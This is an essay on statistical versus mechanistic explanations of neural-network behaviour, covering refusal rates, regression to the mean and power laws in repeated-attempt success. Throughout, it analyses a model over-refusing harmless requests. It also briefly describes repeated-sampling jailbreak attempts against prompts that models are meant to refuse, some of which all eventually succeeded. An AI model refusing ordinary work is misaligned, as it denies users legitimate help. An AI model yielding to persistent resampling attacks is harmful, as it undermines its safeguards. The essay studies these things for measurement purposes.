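# Mechanistic and Statistical Explanations of Population-Level Behaviour in Neural Networks

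## What population-level patterns are, and two ways to explain them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical settings, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts using data. Much of what researchers know about how these networks behave consists of rates and distributions, such as how often a language model refuses a request, how often it answers correctly, and which topics its errors cluster in. A population-level pattern is a rate, distribution, curve or cluster that describes a set of cases rather than any single case. Some of these patterns come from a process that researchers can identify inside the network. Others follow from how someone selected, sampled or averaged the cases, and would appear regardless of what happened inside the network. The distinction matters in practice because research on a network's internals is slow,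 and patterns of the second kind have no internal cause to find.

Suppose a developer sends 500 harmless requests to a language model, once each, and the model refuses 60 of them, a refusal rate of 12%. One can ask why the model refused a particular request, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. One can also ask why the rate is 12% rather than 2% or 40%, why another model refuses 15% of the same requests, or why this model refused only 8% of them before its last update. Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others. The word "kill" may well explain why the model refused the question about the frozen program, but it does not explain the 12% rate, which also depends on how many similar requests the developer included. The word also cannot explain the rise since the update on its own, because it was in the request before the update too.

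Epidemiologists met the same confusion. In *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations*, which grew out of a 1984 lecture, Rose separated the causes of individual cases from the causes of the incidence rate. He pointed out that if everyone in a population is equally exposed to the agent a disease requires, comparing the sick with the healthy cannot detect that agent, only what makes some people more susceptible. A commentary on the paper in *Public Health Classics* concludes more generally that differences within a population and differences between populations may have different causes.

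The same mistake is possible with refusals. Suppose all 500 requests included the same instruction to be cautious, and that this instruction accounts for most of the refusals. A developer who compares the 60 refused requests with the 440 answered ones will find alarming words and odd phrasing in the refused ones, but she won't find the instruction, because every request included it. To detect its effect, she has to run the same requests without it and compare the two refusal rates.

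### Three populations behind one percentage

In this report, a population is the set of cases over which someone computes a rate. For language models, these cases may be repeated samples on one prompt, many prompts, or many training runs.

Repeated samples on one prompt can differ because a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) at each position, and a separate sampling step draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most likely token. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draws). Another language model labelled the responses. One request for copyrighted material got 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones. Because the model usually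 did not refuse that request, asking why it refused is a little misleading. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts changed label at least once over the 20 runs. Some of that variation does not come from the sampling step. Even at temperature zero, where the sampler always takes the most likely token, 5% to 12% of prompts changed label across the five seeds. Larsen attributes this to inconsistent labelling and, probably, to rounding on the graphics processors.

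A refusal rate is usually calculated over many prompts. In Larsen's data, it ranged from 78.5% for Google's Gemma 3 12B to 92.5% for Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B. The rate depends on the prompts as much as on the model. Larsen used requests that a model should refuse, whereas the 500 prompts in the example are requests it should answer, so every refusal among them is an over-refusal. The rate also depends on who labels the responses. For the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, it was 83.1% with one judge and 79.3% with another.

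Training runs form a population because training involves chance. A random seed fixes the starting weights and often the order of the data. *Signal and Noise* (2025) defines seed noise as the standard deviation of the final score among runs that share a configuration and differ only in the seed. Seed noise can be large: *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three training runs of one recipe, in which the share of answers that lacked the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%. Other behaviours vary much less. The language of the model's written reasoning, Greek, did not vary at all across the same three runs, and *PolyPythias* (2025), a comparison of fifty pre-training runs, found language modelling largely stable across seeds. A single run doesn't show how much a behaviour varies between seeds, so a developer who trained once and got 41% might look for a fault in the recipe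 when another seed would have given 3%.

### Describing a pattern and explaining it

A statistical description gives a pattern and its uncertainty, but not the reason the pattern holds. It can be quite elaborate. For example, Larsen found that prompts with words such as "bomb" or "hack" were treated more consistently than others (a correlation of 0.18), that prompts of several sentences were treated less consistently (−0.21), and that such surface features partly predicted which prompts would be unstable.

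Some philosophers have counted findings like these as explanations. On the statistical-relevance account, X explains Y whenever the probability of Y given X differs from the probability of Y. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) contrast this account with the kind of explanation they favour in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Hot weather then explains ice-cream sales, but they remark that the number of shark attacks might too. A developer can use a correlation between alarming words and consistent refusals to decide where to look for unstable prompts, but the correlation is still a description.

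A statistical explanation derives the pattern from facts about distributions, such as selection, independence or spread, and cites no internal causes. Suppose the developer repeats her test every week with 500 fresh requests from the same large pool, and the refusal rate varies from week to week (12%, 10.4%, 13.6%, 11%). Over many weeks she finds that the rates have a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, which describes the pattern. To explain it, she needs the premises that the draws are independent and that a request from the pool has a 12% chance of being refused. The standard deviation of a rate p over n such draws is √(p(1 − p)/n), which for p = 0.12 and n = 500 is 1.45 points. She should therefore expect about this much variation, and she should expect the same from a different network, or from drawing coloured balls from a bag, as long as the two premises hold. The derivation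 takes the 12% as given and does not explain where it comes from.

In *Autonomous Statistical Explanations and Natural Selection*, Ariew, Rice and Rohwer (2015) defend explanations of this form in evolutionary biology. They hold that modern geneticists explain changes in the frequency of a trait by deriving them from statistical properties of the population, such as the mean and variance of fitness. Shapiro and Sober had criticised this view because they took it to imply that natural selection has no causal power, a claim they thought only experiments could support. Ariew and colleagues reply that what causes a change is a separate question from what explains it, and that a derivation can explain a change even if a population-level cause exists. Similarly, each of the 60 refusals has causes inside the network, but the weekly variation can be explained without citing any particular one of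 them.

A statistical explanation may still seem unsatisfying. Millière and Buckner (2024) observe in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that knowledge of a mechanism offers opportunities for control that a general law does not. The formula √(p(1 − p)/n) does not help a developer reduce refusals, but she can use it to avoid crediting this week's adjustment with a drop that chance alone could easily have produced.

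A mechanistic explanation describes the parts of a network, and the causal interactions between them, that produce a behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) uses the current definition from philosophy of science, in which a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised so as to produce or maintain a phenomenon. The organisation matters as much as the parts. Millière and Buckner point out that one could in principle write out a whole language model as a single mathematical function and still not explain what it does in a given context. They adopt an interventionist test for causes, in which X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability distribution of Y, with everything else held fixed. Because the test includes changes in probability, a mechanism can account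 for a rate as well as a single output.

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP classified an apple as a phone after someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. Pointing to the label as what influenced the model does not explain why it relied on the label rather than the fruit. Researchers then found units inside the network that responded to both images and text, which let them explain the error and predict what the model would do with other labels.

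Mechanistic interpretability is the search for explanations of this sort, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the field by four conditions. An explanation must be causal-mechanistic, with no gap in the chain from cause to effect. It must be ontic, referring to things really present in the network and not to convenient idealisations. It must be falsifiable. It must also be model-level, explaining the network that turns a text into probabilities for the next token, and not the larger system that samples from those probabilities, adds instructions or calls on other tools.

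This last condition limits how much of a rate a mechanism can explain. A refusal rate is a property of a whole system on a particular set of prompts. A mechanism in the strict sense can explain why a network gives a high probability to an apology after a question about killing a program. Explaining a rate of 12% also requires the sampling rule, the mix of requests and the judge's labels. A full explanation of the rate will therefore usually have a statistical part, even when someone has found the mechanism.

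### Words for the inside of a network

When a network processes a text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it on. A list of 4,000 activations is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, and a direction in that space is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the whole list. Early work on image models suggested that single units represented single things, such as red or a vertical edge. According to Williams and colleagues, many researchers now suppose that networks encode features (properties of the input that the network uses) as directions spread over many units. For instance, the refusal direction separates prompts that a model refuses from prompts that it answers. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) uses "circuit" to mean a set of features that the network's weights connect into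 a computation.

Finding a property in the activations does not show that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare the situation to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough instruments, one might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not use the word. To test whether a network uses a property, researchers change the activations and observe what happens to the output. In ablation they remove a component or a direction, and in steering they add a direction. If ablating a direction took the refusal rate from 12% to 1%, that would be good evidence that the direction has a causal role in refusals, but it would not yet show why the rate had been 12%.

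A sparse autoencoder re-expresses activations as a few active features out of many, in the hope that each has a readable meaning. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that anyone who uses one has already committed to the theory that features are sparse and combine linearly. Williams and colleagues discuss the problem of "feature splitting", in which the experimenter's choices affect how many features come out and how fine-grained they are, and researchers lack a principled way to choose between the results.

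### Whether there is a difference to explain

Before trying to explain her 12% rate, the developer should find out how much of it is noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The standard error is then the same 1.45 points that described the week-to-week variation, but here it measures how far the observed 12% may be from the rate over the whole population. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from about 9.2% to 14.8%.

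The model that refused 15% of its 500 requests has a standard error of 1.60 points. If the developer has only the two totals, the standard error of the difference is √(1.45² + 1.60²), or 2.16 points, so the three-point gap is 1.4 standard errors. Two models with identical underlying rates would show a gap at least this large about one time in six. There may therefore be no difference to explain, but she hasn't shown that the models are alike either, since the interval for the difference runs from about −1 to +7 points. Gaps of this kind are common in published comparisons. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such tests, a two-point gap on a benchmark of a few thousand items is frequently within the noise.

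She can estimate the difference more precisely if both models received the same requests and she kept the individual results. Suppose that both refused 50 of the requests, the first model alone refused 10, and the second alone refused 25. The totals are still 60 and 75, but the standard error of the difference falls to about 1.2 points, so the gap is now 2.5 standard errors. This paired comparison is more precise because models tend to fail on the same items, or in this case refuse the same requests, and that shared variation drops out of the difference. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, puts the smallest detectable gap between two typical models at 11 points without pairing, and at 2 to 4 points with pairing and several answers averaged per problem.

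This calculation assumes that the requests are independent and fairly numerous. If the 500 were 50 requests, each worded ten ways, and the wording never changed the result, the effective number would be 50 and the interval would widen to 3% to 21%. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test. The normal formula also fails on small sets. If a model refuses none of 20 requests, the formula wrongly gives an interval of zero width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead; the Wilson interval here runs from zero to about 16%. None of these intervals corrects for a developer searching many subsets of her requests and reporting the worst.

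Collecting more answers per request reduces only part of the uncertainty. Wang calls this part prediction noise, which comes from different answers to one question, and separates it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Suppose the network refuses 60 of the requests every time and the other 440 never. With ten answers to each, the developer has 5,000 results, and if she pools them as though they were independent, she gets a standard error of 0.46 points. That is too large for these 500 requests, since their refusal rate is exactly 12% with no uncertainty, and too small by a factor of three for the pool they came from. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) cites a smaller discrepancy from repeated runs of coding tests, where the pooled interval was about twice as wide as it should have been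 for the fixed problems and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones.

The developer could not have known from a single answer to each request that she had a network of this kind. Sixty refusals out of 500 are equally consistent with a network that refuses each request with a probability of 12%, and for that network there would be no point in asking what sets the 60 refused requests apart.

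## Regression to the mean: an explanation that needs no mechanism

Suppose the developer runs the 60 refused requests again without changing anything. A network that refuses every request with probability 12% will refuse only about 7 of them this time, while one that always refuses the same requests will refuse all 60. Most networks are presumably somewhere in between, so the refusal rate among the 60 will fall by an amount that depends on how much of the first result was due to chance. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of cases selected for an extreme result to give a less extreme one when measured again. It is the standard example in a philosophical dispute about whether statistics alone can fully explain a pattern.

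### Galton's puzzle

The Victorian scientist Francis Galton came across the effect in heredity. Very tall parents tend to have tall children, but on average the children are closer to ordinary height than their parents. The proportions of tall, medium and short people still stay about the same, even though the extremes might seem bound to disappear after a few generations. Ariew and colleagues retell an example of Galton's with 100 giants and 100 medium men, in which the medium men are hardier, more fertile and more likely to have children like themselves. According to Galton, the proportions do not change in the second generation, although these advantages ought to leave it with fewer giants.

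Heights in a large population roughly follow the normal distribution, a bell-shaped curve that scientists had already found in games of chance and errors of observation. Adolphe Quetelet, an astronomer who turned to social science, read the curve as a sign of hidden causes. He attributed the average height to constant causes that act on everyone, and the spread around it to accidental causes that make individuals deviate from the average. He also used statistics to look for causes elsewhere. When censuses of more than 14 million people showed an excess of boys, he split the population into categories, compared their averages with the overall one, and concluded that the likely cause was an age difference between the men and the women.

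Galton wanted to know why the whole curve came back in every generation. Holmes and Ariew stress in *Statistical Autonomous Explanations and the Patterns of Nature* that he did not deny that the curve arises from many small causes. He thought those causes did not explain why the curve persisted. The philosopher Ian Hacking later called Galton's explanation "autonomous", meaning that one can use a statistical law to explain something without first reducing the law to underlying causes, though such a reduction may still be possible.

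The quincunx, a device Galton invented, helps to show where reversion comes from. Small balls fall through rows of offset pins, bouncing left or right at random, and pile up in a bell-shaped heap. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) describes what happens if someone stops the balls partway and then lets them fall further. The balls from a compartment on the far left end up, on average, directly below it. But the balls that finish in a far-left compartment came, on average, from nearer the centre, because there were more balls in the centre that could drift left than balls at the edge that could drift right.

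The same reasoning applies to families. On average, tall adults are taller than both their parents and their grown children. Shiffrin and colleagues point out that someone who saw only the comparison with parents might attribute it to improvements in diet. Better diet may have played a part, but it can't explain why the children of tall parents are shorter than their parents.

### The two steps of the explanation

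Ariew and colleagues find two steps in Galton's explanation. He first assumed that the population fits an idealised statistical distribution, in this case the normal curve. He then deduced the pattern from the mathematics of that distribution.

*Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* illustrates reversion with a numerical example. Parents and children both have a mean height of 68.2 inches, with standard deviations of 2 and 2.8 inches respectively, and the correlation between their heights is 0.5. The slope of the line that predicts a child's height from a parent's is 0.5 × 2.8/2, or 0.7. If a parent is 70.2 inches tall, one standard deviation above the parents' mean, the child's predicted height is 69.6 inches, half a standard deviation above the children's mean.

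Reversion can leave the spread of heights unchanged. If heights vary equally in both generations and are measured in standard deviations from the mean, a correlation of 0.5 means that a child's height is half the parent's plus a remainder unrelated to the parent's height. Halving alone would cut the variance (the square of the standard deviation) from 1 to 0.25, but the remainder adds 0.75, which brings the total back to 1. Very tall parents have children who are shorter than they are on average, but enough children of ordinary parents turn out very tall to keep the share of very tall people steady.

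The first step needs justification because not every population fits the normal curve. Holmes and Ariew list three conditions from earlier work by Ariew and co-authors: the population can be sampled at random, the trials are independent, and there are enough of them. They also use a method called maximum entropy to extend the account to other distributions, including the exponential and the power law (which averaging over unequal cases can also produce). Maximum entropy selects the distribution that assumes the least beyond a few constraints, such as a fixed mean, so the details of individual cases matter only if they affect those constraints.

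Ariew and colleagues give a second example from physics, the change in pressure when a mole of gas expands at constant temperature. One could in principle explain the change by following each of the 6 × 10²³ molecules and its collisions. Physicists instead make general assumptions about the distribution of molecular speeds and the forces in collisions, and derive P dV + V dP = R dT, which relates changes in pressure, volume and temperature. At constant temperature the right-hand side is zero, so doubling the volume halves the pressure.

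The second method is much easier, and Ariew and colleagues think it also provides information that the first does not. It shows that a vast number of other molecular paths would have led to the same final pressure, which a description of the actual paths does not reveal. They compare the case with what the philosopher Elliott Sober called equilibrium explanation, which shows that an outcome would have occurred under any of many different causal histories.

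Put roughly, the argument for autonomous statistical explanation is this:

1. To explain a pattern is to show what it depends on.
2. Some patterns in populations follow from statistical facts, such as the distribution of the cases and the correlation between two measurements.
3. Many different sets of individual causes are compatible with the same statistical facts, and the pattern would appear under any of them.
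4. The pattern therefore does not depend on which set of causes is the actual one, and a description of the actual causes would not improve the explanation.

Ariew and colleagues do not claim that such explanations are always better than causal ones.

### A network that nobody changed

The argument is easier to assess with an example in which everything can be calculated. Suppose that a developer has 10,000 harmless prompts, and that the model refuses each one with its own fixed probability p. These probabilities follow a Beta(1,9) distribution, from a standard family for quantities between 0 and 1, with density 9(1 − p)⁸ and mean 10%. Of the prompts, 61% have a refusal probability below 10%, 4% have one above 30%, and only about one in 500 has one above 50%.

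The developer samples ten responses to each prompt and counts the refusals. To predict the future refusal rate for a prompt with k refusals, she multiplies the density by the probability of k refusals in ten, which is proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ. The result is another Beta distribution, Beta(1 + k, 19 − k), with a mean of (1 + k)/20. For a prompt with five refusals, the mean is 6/20, or 30%.

| Refusals in the first ten samples | Prompts, out of 10,000 | Rate in first run | Expected rate in second run |
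|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,737 | 0% | 5% |
| 1 | 2,632 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1,393 | 20% | 15% |
| 3 | 697 | 30% | 20% |
| 4 | 325 | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 139 | 50% | 30% |
| 6 or more | 77 | 64% | 37% |

The model refused 139 prompts exactly five times in ten on the first run. On the second run, their refusal rate fell by 20 points, although the model had not changed. The reason is the same as in the quincunx. A prompt with a true refusal probability of 50% has a 25% chance of getting exactly five refusals in ten, compared with 10% for a prompt with a true probability of 30%. But prompts near 30% are about 15 times as common as prompts near 50%, so they supply about six times as many of the 139. Only 3% of the 139 have a true refusal probability of at least 50%.

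The pattern also holds in reverse. If the developer picks the prompts that got exactly five refusals in the second run, their refusal rate in the first run will also average about 30%. A change made to the model between the runs could not explain this.

Ariew and colleagues accept that deducing a pattern is not enough to explain it. One can deduce the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow, for example, but the shadow does not explain the height. They argue that a statistical explanation also shows how the pattern would have differed if the statistical facts had been different. The Beta calculation does this. If the developer had taken 20 samples per prompt and picked the prompts with 10 refusals, she should have expected a refusal rate of 37% on the second run. With 50 refusals out of 100, she should have expected 46%. If every prompt had the same true refusal probability of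 10%, the rate would have fallen to 10%. The calculation also shows that a network with a quite different mechanism for refusing would show the same fall if its probabilities had the same spread.

### Whether causes would add anything

Not everyone accepts that the causes would add nothing. *Regression explanation and statistical autonomy* (Witteveen, 2019) discusses the philosopher Marc Lange's argument that a fact explained by regression can in principle also be explained by a conjunction of causal histories. For Galton, this would mean the life history of every parent and child. For a language model, the developer could actually write the conjunction down. With the weights, the settings and the seeds that fix the sampler's draws, the developer could reconstruct all 1,390 responses to the 139 prompts in each run and deduce that the rate fell from 50% to, say, 30.6%.

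Whether this explains the fall seems to depend on which fact is in question. The reconstruction explains why these prompts fell by 19.4 points on these seeds, and does so more exactly than the Beta calculation. But it doesn't show that almost any other seeds would have given a similar fall. The developer could find that out by repeating the reconstruction for thousands of seeds, but she would then be estimating a distribution, which is what the statistical explanation starts from. It is hard to see what a single causal history adds to an explanation of why prompts picked this way fall by about 20 points. Witteveen likewise maintains that causal histories cannot deepen a regression explanation, even though the facts it explains have causes. Witteveen also thinks that Lange's argument misunderstands statistical autonomy, and that Hacking and Ariew and colleagues failed to capture what that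 autonomy is.

Although the seeds determine the responses, using probabilities need not reflect ignorance, because an explanation can leave the seeds out on purpose. Matthen, in *Drift and “Statistically Abstractive Explanation”*, defends explanations that leave out factors that affect the outcome but are extraneous to the question. An economist studying how prices affect demand, for instance, might average over the colour of the price tickets, even if the colour affects some sales. The outcome is then uncertain only because of what the economist left out. Matthen concludes that it is a mistake to treat random drift in evolution as a force that acts on populations. Regression isn't a force either. The model's probability of refusing each of the 139 prompts doesn't change, and nothing pulls it towards 10%.

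Woodward (2025) argues more generally, in *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation*, that a probability below 1 never explains why an individual event happened, or why an event happened with a certain frequency, since both could have turned out otherwise even if the probability had been the same. A theory can instead explain the probability itself. If someone wonders why an ice cube is melting in warm water, saying that ice cubes in warm water very probably melt does not help much. Explaining what that high probability depends on would help more.

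If Woodward is right, the Beta calculation explains why the expected rate in the second run is 30%, but not why the developer observed 30.6%. This restriction is reasonable and matters little here, because the second-run rate for 139 prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 points and so will fall within three points of 30% about 95% of the time. The calculation also meets Woodward's requirement for an explanation, since it shows how the expected rate depends on the spread of probabilities and the number of samples.

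In *Scientific Misunderstanding*, Kellen and Spektor (2026) make a more practically important objection. Shiffrin and colleagues had written that regression to the mean always occurs when two paired measures are imperfectly correlated. Kellen and Spektor reply that it is a property of certain distributions, and that others show regression away from the mean. Which one a dataset shows is an empirical question, and they hold that such a property "cannot itself serve as an explanation".

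A network's behaviour can also move away from the mean on a second run. If a second model never refuses five-sixths of prompts and refuses each of the rest with a probability of 60%, its overall refusal rate is also 10%. But any prompt that it refused five times in ten must have a 60% refusal probability, so the rate among such prompts will rise from 50% to 60% in the second run. Regression looks universal because the slope of a straight-line fit, measured in standard deviations, equals the correlation and is therefore below 1, but the average at a particular value need not lie on that line.

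Saying "it's just regression to the mean" therefore explains very little. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* attributes a well-known finding about people's overestimates of their own ability to a statistical artefact, and similarly argues that whatever underlies regression needs an explanation in each application. For the first network, the explanation is the spread of the refusal probabilities, the independence of the samples, and the fact that the model did not change. The 20-point fall follows from these premises. Kellen and Spektor's objection applies to the label, but I don't think it applies to a derivation whose premises someone has checked.

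The premises themselves have causes. The spread of the probabilities results from how the developers trained the model and which prompts they chose, and explaining why it resembles Beta(1,9) rather than the two groups of the second model may well require a mechanism. Ariew and colleagues allow for part of this when they note that the likelihood of the pattern depends on how well the idealised model fits real conditions.

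The historian Stephen Stigler has argued that Galton's regression gave a purely mathematical solution to a problem that heredity posed for Darwin's theory. *Was regression to the mean really the solution to Darwin's problem* (Krashniak and Lamm, 2017) rejects that argument as problematic. The calculation with heights gives at least one reason for caution, because a normal curve in one generation produces the same curve in the next only if the remainder has a variance of exactly 0.75. With a variance of 1 the spread would grow, and with 0.5 it would shrink. Whether the remainder has the variance needed to keep the population stable is a question about biology.

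### Crediting a change that did nothing

Scientists still propose causes for patterns that regression would produce anyway. *Regression to the mean can explain saturation of geomagnetic storms* discusses why the Earth's magnetic response to the solar wind appears to level off as the wind gets stronger. Random error in measurements of the wind can produce this pattern even without a physical limit on the response.

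A developer could easily make this mistake with refusals. Suppose she takes the 139 prompts with five refusals as borderline cases, adds an instruction telling the model that many harmless questions contain violent words, and runs them again. The refusal rate falls from 50% to 30%, and she credits the instruction. Error bars would not reveal her mistake, because the fall is more than thirteen standard errors. The fall is real, but it would have happened without the instruction. She might also notice that the rate for the 4,737 prompts with no refusals has risen to 5%, and conclude that the instruction has made the model more likely to refuse ordinary questions. If she reran all 10,000 prompts, she would see that the overall rate was still about 10%.

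An untreated comparison group prevents the error. The developer splits the 139 prompts at random and reruns 70 with the new instruction and 69 with the old one. If the new instruction does nothing, both groups will come out near 30%. If it cuts each prompt's refusal probability by a third, the treated group will come out near 20% and the untreated group near 30%. The estimated effect is then 10 points, with a standard error of about 2.7, rather than the 30 points that a comparison with the first run would give.

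She has to select the comparison group by the same rule as the treated group. If she used prompts with a single refusal instead, she would expect their rate to stay at 10%, and the whole 20-point fall in the treated group would look like an effect of the instruction.

A second remedy is to draw fresh samples. This suits networks better than patients because one can run the same prompt under both conditions. The developer uses the first run only to choose the prompts. She then takes ten new samples per prompt with the old instruction and ten with the new one, and compares the two sets. The old instruction now gives a baseline of about 30%. This method takes twice as many responses as splitting the group, but each prompt is compared with itself, and the standard error for the same 10-point effect falls to about 1.6 points.

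Either remedy can fail if she reuses the random seeds from the first run. With the old instruction and the old seeds, the model will largely repeat its earlier responses, so the untreated rate will stay near 50%. The new instruction changes the model's input, so the same seeds may produce quite different responses. Regression would then appear mostly in the treated results, and she would again credit the instruction with a fall it did not cause. She therefore needs new seeds for both conditions.

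The error can also arise when she tests several changes and keeps the best. Shiffrin and colleagues describe how the oil company ARCO usually found less oil than it expected when it won an auction for drilling rights, because the winning bid tended to come from the company with the most optimistic estimate. Suppose the developer tries ten rewordings of her instruction on 500 fresh requests each, and none changes the true refusal rate of 12%. The lowest of the ten measured rates will average about 9.8%. If she adopts that rewording and tests it on another 500 requests, she should expect 12% again. Error clusters chosen for their high error rates will likewise tend to have lower rates on new data.

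## Patterns produced by averaging over unequal cases

Suppose the developer keeps sampling responses to each of her 10,000 harmless prompts and tracks the share of prompts that the model has never refused. If every prompt had a refusal probability of 10%, this share would fall to 35% after ten samples per prompt and to about 0.003% after a hundred. If the probabilities instead followed a Beta(1,9) distribution, which has the same mean, the share after k samples would be 9/(9 + k), which is 47% after ten samples, as in the first row of the earlier table, and 8% after a hundred.

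For each prompt, every new sample cuts the chance of having avoided a refusal by the same proportion. When that chance is averaged over all the prompts, each new sample cuts it by a smaller proportion than the last, so the average curve does not describe any of the prompts. Statisticians call a population of cases with different underlying probabilities a mixture. Mixtures explain a regularity in how success grows with repeated attempts, and they matter in a dispute about whether language models acquire abilities suddenly.

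### From exponential curves to a power law

When a program can check the answers to a problem, a model can attempt it many times and needs to succeed only once. Brown and colleagues (2024) found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate over a set of problems is roughly ak⁻ᵇ, where k is the number of attempts per problem, and a and b depend on the model and the test. This is a power law, so every doubling of k multiplies the negative logarithm by the same factor, 2⁻ᵇ. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, noted that this is puzzling because a single problem should behave differently.

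Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt. The probability that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the probability of success within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When (1 − p)ᵏ is small, the negative log of this success rate is approximately (1 − p)ᵏ, because −log(1 − x) is approximately x for small x. This falls exponentially with k, since each attempt multiplies it by 1 − p. If p is 0.5, the chance that all nine of nine attempts fail is about 0.2%, and a tenth attempt halves it.

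Now suppose the problems vary, and p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The mean of p is still 0.5, but the average failure rate after k attempts is the integral of (1 − p)ᵏ from 0 to 1, which is 1/(k + 1). After nine attempts it is 10%, about fifty times the rate for the single problem. Halving it to 5% takes ten more attempts, and halving it again takes another twenty.

The average rises more slowly with later attempts because the easy problems tend to be solved early. The problems that remain unsolved after nine attempts have a mean success probability of only 1/11, so the tenth attempt solves about 9% of them, whereas the first attempt solved half of all the problems. On any given problem, the tenth attempt is exactly as likely to succeed as the first, but a developer who saw only the average might suspect that the model's later attempts are worse, perhaps because it has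 run out of approaches.

The uniform distribution is a special case. After many attempts, only problems with a very small p still affect the average, and for these (1 − p)ᵏ is close to e⁻ᵏᵖ. Suppose that the density of p near zero behaves like Cpᵇ⁻¹ for some constants C and b. The average failure rate is then approximately

∫ Cpᵇ⁻¹e⁻ᵏᵖ dp = CΓ(b)k⁻ᵇ,

as one can see by substituting u = kp. Γ(b), the gamma function, is a constant once b is fixed. The result is a power law with exponent b. For the uniform distribution C and b are both 1, which gives 1/k, close to the exact 1/(k + 1).

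Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions, if the negative log of the average success rate follows a power law with exponent b at large k, the density near zero must behave like pᵇ⁻¹. One can therefore deduce the density from the curve, but it is the density that explains the curve, just as a flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow. Removing the hardest problems would change the curve, but stopping after fewer attempts would not make any problem easier.

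The power law requires enough problems that the model almost never solves, in the right proportions. Variation in difficulty alone does not produce it. If p, the chance of solving a problem on one attempt, were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after 99 attempts would be 1%. If p were spread evenly between 0.1 and 1, it would be about 3 in ten million. When p has a minimum above zero, the average failure rate eventually falls exponentially.

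### The evidence from repeated attempts

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this account on Brown's data for Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. The models had made 10,000 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. The single-attempt success rates had the required tail near zero, and the fitted exponents rose from 0.194 for the smallest model to 0.370 for the largest. To halve the negative log of its success rate, the smallest model needs about 36 times as many attempts, and the largest needs about 6.5 times as many.

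They also plotted each problem separately and found the expected exponential curves. These plots are weaker evidence than they seem, because the standard estimator uses only the number of successes in the 10,000 attempts and gives a nearly exponential curve regardless of their order. The better reason to accept the exponential is that each attempt was a fresh sample from an unchanged model.

The theorems hold only for large k, when nearly every problem has been solved at least once. On its fitted curve, the 12-billion-parameter model solves 1.6% of the problems on the first attempt and 87% within 10,000 attempts, but the smallest model solves only about 26% within 10,000. At that point the negative log of the smallest model's success rate is 1.34 and its failure rate is 0.74, so the derivation's approximation that the two are nearly equal does not yet hold. A set of 128 problems also has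 a hardest one, so its curve must eventually become exponential, or level off if the model can never solve that problem. The power law describes the measured range of k and need not hold beyond it.

A second dataset contains repeated attempts to get several models to comply with 159 prompts they were meant to refuse. Most of the models showed both the tail and the power law. The exception was Meta's Llama 3 8B, whose curve fell faster than any power law. Every prompt succeeded against this model within the permitted number of attempts, so it had no tail of nearly impossible cases. This fits the account, although a missing tail and a fast-falling curve are nearly the same fact. The attempts were also not fully independent, because the experimenters worked in batches of 60 and stopped at the first success.

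The account also helps with forecasting. Forecasters usually plot the measured curve on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fitted a distribution to the success rates of the individual problems and calculated the curve from that. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this reduced the relative error about tenfold, or gave the same accuracy with 100 to 10,000 times less computation.

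*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that Schaeffer co-wrote, explains why straight lines can mislead. Suppose the failure rate after k attempts is 0.95/k + 0.05/k^0.25. A line through the values at one and ten attempts predicts that 0.02% of problems will remain unsolved after 10,000 attempts, but the true figure is 0.5%, because the second term eventually dominates. The paper also criticises the 2025 fitting method for putting too much weight near zero, and replaces it with a beta-binomial model, the same kind of calculation that predicted the developer's second-run refusal rates. With a total budget of 10,000 attempts, this model predicted the results of 10,000 attempts per problem much more accurately than earlier methods did.

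These forecasts assume that attempts are independent and that p stays fixed. A model that revises its earlier work violates both assumptions. *EdgeBench* (2026) reports that continuous runs, in which a system keeps its earlier work, outperform repeated sampling with the same total budget. A curve from such runs might look similar, but averaging over independent attempts alone could not explain it.

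### Why difficulty has this distribution

The derivation takes the distribution of p as given. To explain where it comes from, Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that test designers deliberately include problems of varied difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to results that show an interesting pattern such as a power law. If the second conjecture is right, power laws may be less common than the published cases suggest.

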